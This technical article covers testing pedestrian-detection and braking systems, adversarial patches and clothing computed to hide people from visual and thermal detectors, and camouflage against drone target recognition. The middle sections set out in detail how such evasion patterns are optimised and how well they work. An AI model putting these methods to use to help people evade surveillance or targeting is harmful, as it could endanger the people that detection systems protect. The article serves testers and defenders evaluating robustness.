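The totals for the two kinds of clothing are nearly equal, at 12 of 20 and 13 of 20, but the Accord braked in three of its five runs with standard clothes and in none with workwear. If clothing had no effect, all three braking runs would still fall in the standard-clothes group by chance one time in twelve. The Accord's result is therefore weak evidence on its own, though it fits the CR-V's failure with reflective clothing. The Malibu's improvement from one braking run to three could easily be chance.

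In daylight, no car did worse when the mannequin wore the workwear. AAA also repeated a night test from 2019, in which earlier versions of the same four models had hit the mannequin in all 16 runs. The technology has clearly improved since then.

Reflective clothing is still worth wearing, because most drivers still depend on their own eyes to see pedestrians. Streetsblog's *Alarming Report Shows That Two Auto Braking Systems Can't See People* (2025) reports that Kidd thinks governments should keep recommending it.

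### What pedestrian AEB does on real roads

An IIHS study of crash records found that pedestrian detection reduced pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, but not on unlit roads at night. Under street lighting, the odds of a crash fell by 33%, about the same as in daylight, so the benefit depends on the light rather than the time of day. The study also found no benefit on roads with speed limits of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more, or when the car was turning. A track test with a straight approach at 40 km/h is therefore fairly easy.

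A much larger study gives a smaller benefit. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) pools data from carmakers and the US regulator, NHTSA. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) covers about 17,000 injury crashes in which a single vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a vehicle. To allow for how much each group of cars is driven, it compares these crashes, $P$, with a set of control crashes, $C$. Before statistical adjustment, the estimate is

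$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{P_{\text{with}}/C_{\text{with}}}{P_{\text{without}}/C_{\text{without}}}.$$

After adjustment for driver, road and vehicle, the reduction was 8.5% (95% confidence interval 3.6% to 13.2%). For fatal or serious injuries, it was 10.0% (1.5% to 17.8%).

The two studies don't measure quite the same thing. PARTS includes cyclists, whom a system built for pedestrians may not recognise, and cars from as early as 2015. It also couldn't tell whether the system was switched on. Still, 8.5% is a better starting point than 27% for a safety argument that needs a cautious figure. PARTS found no significant variation with light, but it warns that the sample may have been too small to reveal any, so this doesn't overturn the earlier finding about unlit roads.

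### Fitting the mannequin

Before the clothing study, the CR-V had earned IIHS's second-highest rating, "advanced", for avoiding pedestrians at night. In that test, the mannequins wore black shirts and blue trousers, so the rating did not measure how the car responds to a pedestrian in a reflective jacket.

Test organisations fix the shape, size and surface of mannequins so that two laboratories can get the same result, and their specifications aim to make the mannequin look like a person to both cameras and radar. But the test can mislead developers who use it to choose between versions of their software. Suppose version A stops for the mannequin in 99% of encounters and for people in varied clothes in 90%, while version B stops for both in 96%. In a test of ten runs with no contact allowed, A passes 90% of the time and B only 66%. Even without cheating, a maker that picks the version with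 the better test record will ship A, which hits more than twice as many real pedestrians.

There is no direct proof that any maker has done this. The CR-V also failed to slow for plain black clothes under low beams, so unfamiliar clothing can't be its only weakness. Kidd and Spivey nevertheless warn that the mannequin's specification may encourage narrow designs, and they recommend that testers vary the clothes. Variation works best if the maker doesn't know the outfits in advance, because developers given a published list of five outfits can tune their systems to all five.

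### Misses by age and skin tone

Most test mannequins are also adults, and detectors miss children far more often than adults. The most detailed comparison is *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which they have since revised heavily. They ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four collections and labelled the people in them by apparent age and gender. One collection already had labels for skin tone. They used only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible, and counted a pedestrian as detected if the detector's box overlapped the true one with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5.

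In the revised version, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults on average. Even Faster R-CNN, one of the two most accurate, missed 26.1% of children and 5.2% of adults. At night the average rates rose to 63.2% for children and 37.7% for adults. The images contained only 591 labelled children, but children were consistently missed more often than adults, and an older comparison, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), found the same pattern in all of its 24 best methods.

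The skin-tone result changed between versions of the study. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Greater risk of being hit* reported from the first version that detection was 7.52% more accurate for light-skinned pedestrians, and King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* added that the bias grew in low light. In the revised version, the average miss rates are 30.2% for light skin and 29.7% for dark skin, not a significant difference. Three of the eight detectors miss light-skinned people significantly more often. The average miss rate at night is also higher for light-skinned people, but the percentages imply only 119 dark-skinned pedestrians at night, too few to rule out a moderate gap in either direction.

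Other evidence is also mixed. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) found that a recent YOLO model detected people with darker skin slightly better, though in general photographs, not driving scenes. *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, a paper on posture by Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), cites work that found 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. Testers should keep checking whether their own detector's performance differs by skin tone, but the widely repeated 7.52% figure is out of date.

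For children, size is a likely cause. The height of a person in the image is

$$h = \frac{fH}{Z},$$

where $H$ is their real height, $Z$ their distance and $f$ the focal length in pixels. A child of 1.2 metres at 20 metres is as tall in the image as an adult of 1.8 metres at 30 metres. If the detector needs that many pixels, it finds the child 10 metres later, which costs 0.7 seconds at 50 km/h. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an experimental braking system, likewise found that its problem with children was mainly at long range. A tester can check by comparing the two at matched image heights. If the child still does worse, the cause is something else, such as too few children in the training images.

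All these are miss rates per image, not per encounter, so a rate of 44% doesn't mean that a car hits 44% of children.

### Posture and occlusion

Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. They sorted people by posture, using the marked positions of 17 body points, such as ankles and elbows. The detectors more often missed people whose legs were together, whose elbows were straight, or who were seen from the side. The last group matters most because it includes people crossing in front of a car.

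Detectors missed people more often when the lower body was hidden than when the head was. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector ALFNet had a miss rate about 31 points higher for people with a hidden ankle than for people whose ankle was visible. A hidden eye added only about 5 points. For Cascade R-CNN, the most reliable of the eight detectors, a hidden ankle added about 9 points. These figures don't isolate the effect of the ankle, because a parked car that covers it usually covers the knee as well. But they show that a test with a fully visible mannequin leaves out a common and difficult case.

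### A test matrix and how to read it

The findings above suggest testing six outfits under five kinds of light. The outfits are the mannequin's standard clothes, black, white, a reflective jacket, black with reflective strips, and fluorescent workwear. The kinds of light are daylight, low beams on an unlit road, high beams on an unlit road, and low beams with either 10 or 20 lux of street lighting. Adding four choices of posture and body and three of occlusion gives 360 combinations. Running 60 encounters for each, enough to put an upper bound of about 5% on the failure rate if none fails, would take 21,600 encounters, whereas the plan below needs 550.

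| Block | Clothing | Light | Posture and body | Occlusion | Encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing and light | All six | All five | Adult walking across | None | 30 conditions, 10 each |
| Posture and body | Black; strips on black | Daylight; unlit with low beams | Adult standing side-on, legs together; adult standing and facing the car; child walking across | None | 12 conditions, 10 each |
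| Occlusion | Black; strips on black | Daylight; unlit with low beams | Adult walking across | Lower legs hidden; upper body hidden | 8 conditions, 10 each |
| Random mixtures | Drawn by lot | Drawn by lot | Drawn by lot | Drawn by lot | 50 of the other 310 combinations, once each |

The first three blocks change one or two things at a time, so the team can trace a failure to its cause. The team can use the random block to find combinations that cause detection to fail even though each part is harmless alone, such as a child in white with hidden legs.

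Ten encounters per condition can reveal only large differences. If the car always stops for the mannequin in black clothes but hits it in four of ten runs with strips, chance alone would put all four collisions in the strips group about 4% of the time. Three collisions would not be convincing. With some 50 conditions to compare, one or two are likely to look bad by luck, so the team should do fresh runs of any suspicious condition before blaming the clothing.

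Comparing results across a row of the matrix helps locate the fault. In the insurers' test, the Mazda's braking for black clothes improved from 30% to 84% with more light, which suggests that the camera had too little light. The car did not respond to the strips under any lighting, so better headlamps would probably not have helped with them. A team that records the detector's score in every frame can also tell whether the network missed the mannequin or a later stage discarded the detection.

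Testers should also record how far from the mannequin each car stops, because two cars that avoid the same number of collisions can have very different margins. In AAA's night test with standard clothes, the Camry began to brake automatically about 13 metres from the mannequin and stopped 1.4 to 2.1 metres short. The Tesla began at about 3.2 metres, and in the four runs without a collision it stopped less than half a metre short. Stopping from 40 km/h takes about 6.3 metres even at 1 g, so the Tesla must already have been slowing down. It had warned the driver at about 25 metres, and under the test rules the driver then released the accelerator. AAA's runs don't show whether the car would have braked in time if the driver had ignored the warning.

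The team should report the result for the worst condition as well as the average, and keep a few outfits out of development. If developers retrain the detector on reflective strips, the team should retest it with new strip patterns to see whether the fix carries over to other clothes, because the same strips would show only that it works for that outfit. The retest should also include drives past a reflective jacket on a fence and workwear on a clothes rail, to check that the new version hasn't just learned to brake for anything shiny.

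## Testing pedestrian detection with patterns designed to hide a person

Reflective strips accidentally hid the insurers' mannequin from two cars. Researchers have also deliberately computed prints that hide people, and have tested them on boards, T-shirts and whole outfits. Tests with ordinary clothes measure only a detector's average performance, so a team also has to film someone wearing a pattern optimised against that detector.

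### How researchers compute a pattern

To compute an adversarial patch, researchers freeze the detector's weights and adjust the pixels of the patch instead. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, do this by minimising a sum of three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{obj}} + \alpha L_{\text{nps}} + \beta L_{\text{tv}}$$

Here $L_{\text{obj}}$ is the detector's highest object score in the image. $L_{\text{nps}}$ grows when the patch contains colours that a printer can't reproduce, and $L_{\text{tv}}$ grows when neighbouring pixels differ sharply. The factors $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two penalties.

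The patch starts as random noise. In each optimisation step, the software runs the detector on a batch of photographs to find the people in them. It pastes the current patch at the same place in every person's box, randomly varying its rotation, size, brightness and contrast each time and adding some random noise. It then runs the detector on the altered photographs and measures the scores that remain. Working backwards through the network, it calculates which small change to each pixel of the patch would lower the total score, and makes all those changes at once. The software repeats this step until the scores stop falling.

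The random changes are known as expectation over transformation. Written out, the attacker looks for the patch $P$ that gives the lowest average score,

$$\min_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[f(x \oplus t(P))\big],$$

where $x$ is a photograph, $t$ a random change to the patch, $\oplus$ the pasting and $f$ the score. A patch optimised for a single view can depend on an exact arrangement of pixels, which is lost as soon as the wearer turns a little or the sun goes in. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, checked this by printing one poster computed with random changes and one without. The poster computed with them lowered the detectors' accuracy more, though its advantage shrank when the team counted only the people who disappeared completely.

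Lowering one score isn't enough, because a detector proposes hundreds or thousands of overlapping boxes around a person. If the patch defeats one of them, duplicate removal keeps another. Wu and colleagues therefore add up a penalty over every candidate box $i$,

$$\sum_i \max\{S_i + 1,\, 0\}^2,$$

where a positive score $S_i$ means that the detector has found something. A box with a score of 2 adds 9 to the sum, a box at −0.5 adds 0.25, and a box at −3 adds nothing. The optimisation therefore spends its effort on the boxes that could still give the wearer away.

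The attack's success also depends on which score the attacker lowers. Thys and colleagues tried lowering the score for the class "person", the score for containing any object, and the product of the two. Lowering the object score alone hid the most people. When the class score was part of the objective, the detector tended to report some other class instead, and one patch came to look like a teddy bear.

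The smoothness term adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$L_{\text{tv}} = \sum_{p \in P}\sqrt{d_{\text{down}}(p)^2 + d_{\text{right}}(p)^2}$$

Here $d_{\text{down}}(p)$ and $d_{\text{right}}(p)$ are the differences between pixel $p$ and the pixels just below it and just to its right. If two neighbours have the values 0.2 and 0.9, a camera several metres away may blend them into a single 0.55, which removes any effect of the contrast. Wu and colleagues give another reason for the smoothness term. Their software shrinks the patch to fit each person and skips some pixels almost every time, so the optimisation hardly changes those pixels unless the smoothness term moves them towards their neighbours' values.

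The printability term measures how far each pixel $p$ lies from the nearest colour $c$ in the printer's range $C$:

$$L_{\text{nps}} = \sum_{p \in P}\min_{c \in C}|p - c|$$

Without such a correction, the printer substitutes other colours, and the printed patch differs from the optimised one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, found it hard to choose a good weight for this penalty. Instead, they printed 960 colours on a shirt, fitted a formula that predicts how each one comes out, and applied it during the optimisation.

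Clothes add another difficulty because they fold. Xu and colleagues filmed people moving in shirts printed with a checkerboard, used the corners of the squares to measure how the cloth deformed, and applied those deformations while optimising a pattern to hide the wearer. In simulation, the resulting shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2, an early YOLO detector, in 74% of frames, compared with 48% when they left the deformations out. Wu and colleagues' patches instead worked less well when they added fabric deformations, which they attributed to a harder optimisation. The results may differ because Wu and colleagues used random crumpling rather than deformations measured from real shirts on moving people.

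### From a held board to a whole outfit

Thys and colleagues designed their patch for a board of about 40 by 40 cm, held in front of the body. They measured its effect by pasting it into a standard set of pedestrian photographs. With the best patch, YOLOv2 detected 26.5% of the people it had detected without one, compared with 87.1% for a patch of random noise. They also filmed people holding a printed copy and judged that it worked quite well if held in the right position, but gave no success rate. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector of a different design.

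Xu and colleagues put the pattern on a T-shirt and filmed 24 test videos of two or three people walking, one of whom wore the shirt. A frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer but still found the person in normal clothes. Against YOLOv2, the shirt succeeded in 57% of frames overall, 64% indoors and 47% outdoors. A shirt whose pattern was computed without accounting for cloth deformation reached 37%, and Thys and colleagues' handheld patch, recomputed and printed on the same kind of shirt, reached 18%. The pattern worked within about 20 degrees of straight on and 4 metres of the camera. Success fell sharply at 30 degrees, and beyond 7 metres the camera couldn't resolve the print. The success rate was 63% for someone running in place and 32% for someone sitting.

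Wu and colleagues ran the most careful of the early tests, using still photographs. They photographed posters at 15 locations and sweatshirts at ten, each from the front and back and from two distances. The best sweatshirts hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in about half of the photographs but were much less effective against other detectors. To learn why patterns are less effective when printed, the team also photographed paper printouts of people with paper patches placed on them. These flat patches had no folds and closely matched the computed image, yet they worked only slightly better than the full-size posters. The team concluded that most of the loss in effectiveness comes from the camera's limited resolution, image processing and compression.

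Movement also weakens an attack. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) reports success rates against YOLOv2 of up to 100% for people standing still and 77% for people moving.

A camera loses sight of a patch on the chest when the wearer turns. Printing copies side by side only partly helps, because the camera then records parts of neighbouring copies, a combination the patch was not optimised for. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) designed cloth so that every piece would fool a detector. They trained a small network to generate texture of any size, then searched for a repeating unit whose opposite edges join seamlessly. Any crop of the tiled cloth then looks like one already tested during optimisation. Three people wore the clothes and turned slowly in a circle 2 metres from a camera, in a laboratory and on a brick path, which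 gave 192 frames per garment. The comparison textures included a repeating pattern of random colours. Hu and colleagues report that the clothes significantly lowered the performance of several detectors.

The same group followed this in 2023 with natural-looking textures optimised on 3D models of clothed people. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) recomputed both textures for bodies rendered in varied poses. The 2022 texture hid only 12% of the rendered people from Faster R-CNN, and the 2023 texture hid 4%. These figures may be too low, because teams seldom tune a competitor's method as carefully as their own. They still suggest that a garment that works on someone turning slowly on the spot may fail on someone who bends or walks.

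### Results from 2026

Three papers from 2026 show how the research has developed since. The success rates in the table are the share of people the detector missed, or the share of images or frames in which it missed the person. The exception is TriPatch's simulated result, which is the detector's remaining accuracy.

| Attack | Detectors | Who wore it | Distance and angle | In simulation | When worn |
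|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriPatch, a patch | Seven YOLO versions and Faster R-CNN | Volunteers, in offices and corridors | 0.5 to 1.5 m, up to 30° to either side | Accuracy falls from 100% to between 0.9% and 28.4% | Best from straight ahead |
| VFACamou, shirt and trousers | Eight in simulation, five outdoors | One person, outdoors, filmed by a drone | Varied continuously | 93.0% on Faster R-CNN, 66.9% on YOLOv8 | Effective on several detectors, but with no plain-clothes comparison |
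| AdvDyn, a thermal patch | Seven thermal detectors | People indoors, in a field and in a city | 2 to 8 m, up to 45° to either side | 81.2% on YOLOv5, 24.0% on YOLOv8 | 94.5% indoors, 82.4% in the field, 52.8% in the city |

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) present the TriPatch attack in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*. They argue that attacking only the confidence score lets the rest of the detector compensate, so they add one term that pushes boxes away from the person and another that makes duplicate removal delete more boxes. In simulation, a patch computed on YOLOv9 cut that detector's accuracy to 7.0% of its normal level. They also report accuracy below 45% for every pairing of a training model with a different target model. The paper's text and table headings conflict about which axis lists the target, so it is hard to tell which detectors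 are vulnerable to transferred patches.

The tests in which volunteers wore the patch are much less demanding. The volunteers stood at most 1.5 metres from the camera, a distance that a car at 40 km/h covers in 0.14 seconds, and each combination of distance and angle had 20 trials. Yan and colleagues confirmed that the detector found the volunteers without a patch, but they don't describe a test with a patch of random colours.

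VFACamou covers the body with a printed outfit designed to defeat a drone's detector and blend into the surroundings. During optimisation, the software renders a clothed 3D body from all sides, at several sizes and in lighting estimated from the background photograph. Leaving out the varied sizes cut the attack's success rate on Faster R-CNN from 93% to 59%. The rendered camera looks down at only 2 to 18 degrees, which suits a low, distant drone but not one directly overhead. For the outdoor test, one person wore the printed shirt and trousers while a drone filmed from changing distances and angles. The success rate is the share of frames in which the detector missed that person, so it also counts frames where the person was too small or blurred to be detected in any clothes.

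The TriPatch and VFACamou papers have the same first author, and both use the held patch of Thys and colleagues as a comparison. The patch looked fairly strong in the TriPatch experiments, where it cut Faster R-CNN's accuracy to 39%, but in the VFACamou experiments it hid fewer than 3% of people from the same kind of detector. The TriPatch experiments pasted it on to flat photographs, while the VFACamou experiments tiled it over rendered bodies in many poses. A simulated success rate therefore depends as much on the simulation as on the pattern.

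### Patterns for thermal cameras

Printed colours do nothing to a thermal camera, which records the heat radiation that surfaces give off. How much they give off depends on temperature and on emissivity, the share of the theoretical maximum that a material radiates. Skin and cloth are close to 1, and shiny metal is far lower. A surface also reflects some radiation from its surroundings, so its apparent temperature is roughly

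$$T_{\text{app}}^4 \approx \varepsilon\, T_{\text{body}}^4 + (1-\varepsilon)\, T_{\text{env}}^4,$$

with $\varepsilon$ for emissivity and temperatures in kelvin. Low-emissivity squares on a warm person look like cold squares, and an attacker can arrange them in a computed pattern.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdvDyn*, optimised a grid of eight by six squares, each either cold or at normal temperature, so that the person's features inside the network resemble those of the background. The patch hid people from YOLOv5 in 81.2% of simulated cases, compared with 5.4% for a random patch. The paper reports that the pattern did 41% better than a plain black patch of the same size, which is cold all over and a harder comparison. If that applies to the 81.2%, the black patch hid people in about 40% of cases if the 41% means percentage points, or about 58% if it is a ratio.

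The tests with worn patches included a baseline without a patch, in which the detector found 98.7% of people at distances of 2 to 8 metres and angles of up to 45 degrees. Indoors, the patch's success rate at hiding people was 98.2% at 2 metres and 90.1% at 8 metres. The background made a large difference. The success rate in the city was 52.8%, which is the most useful figure for anyone protecting a street camera. A pattern optimised for fields reached 91.2% in a field but 31.0% in the city, where a pattern optimised for cities reached 80.4%.

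Chen and colleagues therefore built a patch of 24 electrically controlled squares that can switch between patterns. It reached 82.4% in the field and 56.3% in the city when it showed the right pattern for each place. The abstract claims up to 91.55% for switching patches, but that figure fits the results for the fixed patches better than those for the switching device.

Going by the formula, the temperature of the surroundings is another condition to vary. The device changes its emissivity by 0.32. For a surface at 30°C in surroundings at 20°C, that shifts the apparent temperature by about 3°C, close to the 2 to 3°C difference that the team measured. If the surroundings are also at 30°C, the shift is zero and the pattern vanishes, so a thermal patch that works on a cool evening may do nothing on a hot afternoon.

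### Why the controls matter

The figures from Thys and colleagues show how much of a patch's success rate can come from covering someone with any patch. The middle column includes everyone who disappeared, while the last column is limited to people the detector still found behind random noise, which gives $(87.1 - 26.5)/87.1 = 69.6\%$ for the best patch.

| Patch | Missed, compared with no patch | Missed, compared with random noise |
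|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 12.9% | 0% |
| Lowers the "person" score | 22.4% | 11.0% |
| Lowers the product of both scores | 60.7% | 54.9% |
| Lowers the object score | 73.5% | 69.6% |

The correction is small for the strongest patch, but it halves the result for the patch that lowers only the "person" score. The control matters most when the attack is weak or the detector is hard to fool.

Wu and colleagues found a larger effect with a version of Faster R-CNN. Average precision, which summarises accuracy over all confidence thresholds on a scale from 0 to 100, was 82.2 without a patch, 50.0 with a plain grey patch and 21.5 with a patch computed on YOLOv2. The grey patch alone therefore produced more than half of the fall. In another of their tests, a patch computed to hide horses lowered the figure for bicycles from 82.2 to 31.9, but a grey patch lowered it further, to 19.0, so the result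 is weak evidence that the horse patch transfers to bicycles.

Leaving out a control can distort results more outdoors, because the detector already misses distant people. Suppose a drone's detector finds someone in plain clothes in 60 of 100 frames, in a randomly coloured outfit in 45, and in the computed outfit in 30. A test that filmed only the computed outfit would give a success rate of 70%. Compared with plain clothes, the outfit removed 30 of 60 detections, or 50%, which is the benefit the wearer gets from changing clothes. Compared with the random colours, it removed 15 of 45, or 33%, and only this figure measures what the optimisation achieved.

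A sound test therefore has the same person repeat the same route in several outfits:

- **Ordinary clothes**, to find how often the detector misses this person anyway.
- **The same garment in one plain colour**, of the same average brightness as the pattern, to measure the effect of its cut and size.
- **The same garment with the pattern scrambled**, to measure the effect of bright, busy printing.
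- **The computed pattern upside down**, which keeps every colour and shape. Wu and colleagues found that an upside-down poster worked poorly, good evidence that the upright one exploited something specific in the detector.
- **The computed pattern itself.**

For a thermal patch, the plain version should be low-emissivity all over. The team should shuffle the order of the outfits within each session, because otherwise fading light can be mistaken for the effect of a pattern. If possible, whoever labels the results shouldn't know which garment had the computed pattern, although this is hard to arrange with video.

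The number of encounters also limits what the comparison can show. Suppose the detector loses the person in 6 of 20 encounters with the scrambled print and in 12 of 20 with the computed one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 6% of the time, so the team should run more encounters before drawing a conclusion.

### What to vary and what to record

Tests should vary the conditions behind the published failures: distance, the wearer's angle to the camera, the camera's height, posture, light, background, who wears the pattern and, for thermal cameras, air temperature. If the pattern is on a held board, testers should also shift it slightly, since Thys and colleagues found that their patch tended to fail when it wasn't centred on the body. Tests should use the product's own camera with its real compression, because Wu and colleagues attributed most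 of the loss in effectiveness to the camera and its compression.

Distance in metres means little without the size of the person in the image. Xu and colleagues reduced their video to 416 by 416 pixels before running the detector. A camera with four times the focal length in pixels would show the shirt at the same size at 16 metres as it appeared at 4 metres in their reduced video. So the short ranges in these papers don't establish whether a pattern works at the distance where a car has to brake. The tester should record the height of the person in pixels for every frame.

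The confidence threshold has a similar effect. Thys and colleagues used 0.4, Xu and colleagues used 0.7, the VFACamou tests used 0.5 and the worn AdvDyn tests used 0.3. A pattern that lowers a person's score from 0.9 to 0.6 counts as a success at 0.7 and as a failure at the other three thresholds. If the team saves the raw scores, it can later calculate the result for any threshold, including the one the product uses.

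The definition of a miss can change the result even more. In the VFACamou simulations, the 2022 texture of Hu and colleagues hid 8% of people from Faster R-CNN when even a person box that barely touched them counted as a detection. It hid 62% when the box had to overlap the person with an intersection over union of at least 0.5. In most of the additional cases, the model had detected a person but placed the box badly. A braking system might well react to such a box, so testers should count badly placed boxes separately, as Wu and colleagues did.

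All the video tests above count frames, so the T-shirt's 57% could mean that the detector missed the wearer throughout 57% of walks, or that it missed the wearer intermittently in every walk. A tracker would keep following the person through many of the intermittent misses. The record should therefore include the longest unbroken run of misses in each encounter and the distance at which the detector first found the person. Tests of the whole system are needed to show whether those gaps would stop a production car from braking.

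If the team prints ten candidate patterns and keeps the best, it has to measure that pattern's success rate again in new encounters, because its first result may have been partly due to luck.

### How serious the threat is

The usual objections are that these patterns are easy to notice, work only from certain angles, and will stop working after the next software update.

Early patterns are conspicuous, so researchers have built patches from the output of image generators. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes a method that searches among the pictures a generator can produce, so that the patch resembles something real. Making a patch look natural can weaken it. In the TriPatch comparison, a natural-looking patch of this kind was weaker than the patch of Thys and colleagues on all eight detectors. It left YOLOv8 with 25% of its accuracy, compared with 16% for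 the Thys patch.

VFACamou appears stronger, with high success in simulation and colours drawn from military camouflage. The evidence that it blends in is a colour-similarity score, which rose from 64% to 75% when the optimisation included a term for natural appearance. A trial with human observers would be more convincing, since a person wearing the right colours can still stand out through shape or movement. Blending in matters only if someone is watching. A garish jacket would draw a guard's attention at a gate, but no guard watches the video from a car's camera.

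The objection that these patterns work only from certain angles is weaker than it was. Xu and colleagues' T-shirt lost most of its effect at 30 degrees, but researchers have since designed textures for every side of the body. The thermal patch kept a success rate of 91.6% at 45 degrees indoors. These papers include few tests from steeply above or from more than about 15 metres away.

Whether updating a detector helps depends on what changes. Wu and colleagues trained a second copy of YOLOv2 from scratch and tried their YOLOv2 patch on it. Average precision was 10.7 on the original and 7.5 on the new copy, so retraining the same design gave no protection. Changing the design often helps. The T-shirt computed on YOLOv2 had a 13% success rate in simulation when Xu and colleagues tried it on Faster R-CNN, and AdvDyn's success rate fell from 81% on YOLOv5 to 24% on YOLOv8. But the VFACamou outfit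 computed on YOLOv8 hid 14% of people from the newer YOLOv9, while the one computed on the older Faster R-CNN hid 56%. The age of the attacker's model is therefore a poor guide to whether the pattern will transfer.

An attacker can also optimise a pattern against several detectors at once. Xu and colleagues did this by giving the most weight, at each step, to the detector the pattern was fooling least. In simulation, the resulting pattern had a success rate of 53% against YOLOv2 and 47% against Faster R-CNN, compared with 74% and 61% for patterns made for one detector. The shared pattern was less effective, but an attacker using it would not need to know which of the two detectors was in use.

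There is still little evidence that these patterns endanger pedestrians in front of cars. Most tests of worn patterns took place within 8 metres, whereas the Camry in AAA's night test began to brake at about 13 metres, and few people want to go undetected by a car. There is more reason for concern with surveillance cameras and drones, where the wearer may have a motive to hide and the operator may have only the detector's output. In both settings, an updated detector that resists an old pattern may still be vulnerable to a new one. After each update, the team should rerun the old patterns and then compute a new one against the updated model, as an attacker with access to it would.

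## Testing military target recognition against camouflage

An army that wants to hide a truck from a drone can compute a pattern for it, as researchers did for jackets. It can also use paint, nets and dummies, which armies developed to fool people. A team that tests a drone's target recognition therefore has to find out which of these older methods also work against a detector.

### Four aims of camouflage

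| Aim | Typical means | Does it carry over to a detector? |
|---|---|---|
| Blending in | Green paint, nets, cut branches | Yes, but only in the part of the spectrum it covers; green paint doesn't hide a warm engine from a thermal camera |
| Breaking up the outline | Bold shapes that cross the edges of the vehicle | Yes, if the training images contained nothing similar |
| Misleading about course or type | A false bow wave painted on a ship | For type, yes; for course, hardly, because a homing drone corrects its aim in every frame |
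| Imitating something else | Inflatable tanks, decoy drones, outlines painted on concrete | Yes, and the decoy only has to convince the sensor in use |

Russia has painted outlines of submarines and aircraft on its bases to lure incoming missiles, according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. It has also used decoy drones to fool radar. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes foam and wooden drones that carry a Luneburg lens, which returns radar waves towards their source much as a reflective strip returns light. On radar, the drones look enough like armed ones for the defender to treat them as a threat. They cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukraine has since built an interceptor drone for $2,500, which makes it affordable to shoot at decoys.

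Maurin, who served in Ukraine and founded a company that develops decoys, argues that armies should also aim deception at the software that sorts targets. He says the effect on such software is his own proposal and that he hasn't observed it. He expects a system trained on confirmed fakes to recognise them, so a decoy may be most likely to work the first time it is used.

### Dazzle painting in the First World War

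In 1917 the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised "dazzle" painting, which covered ships in bold, clashing shapes. He wanted to make German submarine commanders misjudge a ship's course, even if the paint made the ship easier to see. Commanders had to estimate speed and heading from cues such as the height of the masts and the angle of the bow, as the analyst Lauren Kahn explains in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026).

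An error in judging a ship's heading could make a torpedo miss. A torpedo at 35 knots takes about 56 seconds to cover 1,000 metres, and a ship at 10 knots moves 286 metres in that time. If the ship's course is at 45 degrees to the line of sight, it moves 202 metres across that line. A commander who judges the angle to be 20 degrees expects it to move only 98 metres across, so his torpedo passes about 104 metres from the part of the ship he aimed at, roughly the length of a freighter.

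Wartime figures don't settle whether the paint saved ships. Fast Company (2026) gives these results from a 1918 analysis by the British Admiralty:

| | Dazzle-painted ships | Unpainted ships |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked, per sailing | 1.47% | 1.12% |
| Sank after a torpedo hit | 43% | 54% |
| Hits that struck amidships | 41% | 52% |

The lower share of hits amidships fits Wilkinson's theory that the paint spoils attackers' aim. But submarines attacked painted ships more often. If the same share of attacks ended in a hit for both groups, painted ships sank about 5% more often per sailing than unpainted ones, which is practically no difference. The groups may also have differed in size, speed, route and escort. Large ships are more likely to survive a hit and may also be more tempting targets, so if the painted ships were larger, their size alone could explain much of this pattern.

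The American figures look better for dazzle. Harold Van Buskirk counted 78 unpainted and 18 painted American merchant ships over 2,500 tons sunk between March and November 1918. But these counts leave out how many voyages each group made. If painted ships made 19% of the voyages, their risk was the same as that of unpainted ships, because they also made up 19% of the losses. If they made half, their risk was 77% lower. Convoys spread during the same years as dazzle, so it is even harder to credit the paint for any difference.

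Later experiments found modest effects. In *Dazzle Camouflage Affects Speed Perception* (2011), Nicholas Scott-Samuel and colleagues found that some high-contrast patterns moving on a screen looked about 7% slower than they were, but only at high speed. In 2025, Samantha Strong and Tim Meese of Aston University reanalysed a 1919 experiment with model ships and found a "horizon effect", in which a ship seems to travel more nearly along the horizon than it does. This effect was larger than the paint's and also occurred with the paint edited out, although Fast Company attributes it to the painted lines.

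These results concern human judgements of motion, which mattered in 1918 because a torpedo couldn't change its aim after launch. A drone with a camera can correct its aim in flight, so any benefit that striped paint has against it must come from the detector failing to recognise the vehicle.

### How to compute camouflage for a vehicle

A patch on a jacket is nearly flat, but a vehicle's camouflage has to work from every side, and each view shows a different part of it. Researchers therefore optimise the paint on a 3D model. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, describe a recent version of the process:

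1. They photograph the vehicle from many sides and reconstruct it by "3D Gaussian splatting", which represents an object as a large cloud of soft-edged blobs. Each blob has a position, a shape, an opacity and a colour.
2. They separate the paint from the light. Ordinary splatting stores a colour that changes with the viewing direction, so the optimiser could make a door one colour from the left and another from the right, which paint can't do. Lou and colleagues instead give each blob a fixed base colour, a roughness and a metallic value, and calculate how it looks under a chosen light.
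3. They render the vehicle with a differentiable renderer. An ordinary renderer makes abrupt decisions about which surface covers each pixel. A differentiable one makes these transitions gradual, so the software can work backwards from the detector's score to each point on the paint.
4. They optimise the paint over many camera positions and kinds of light.
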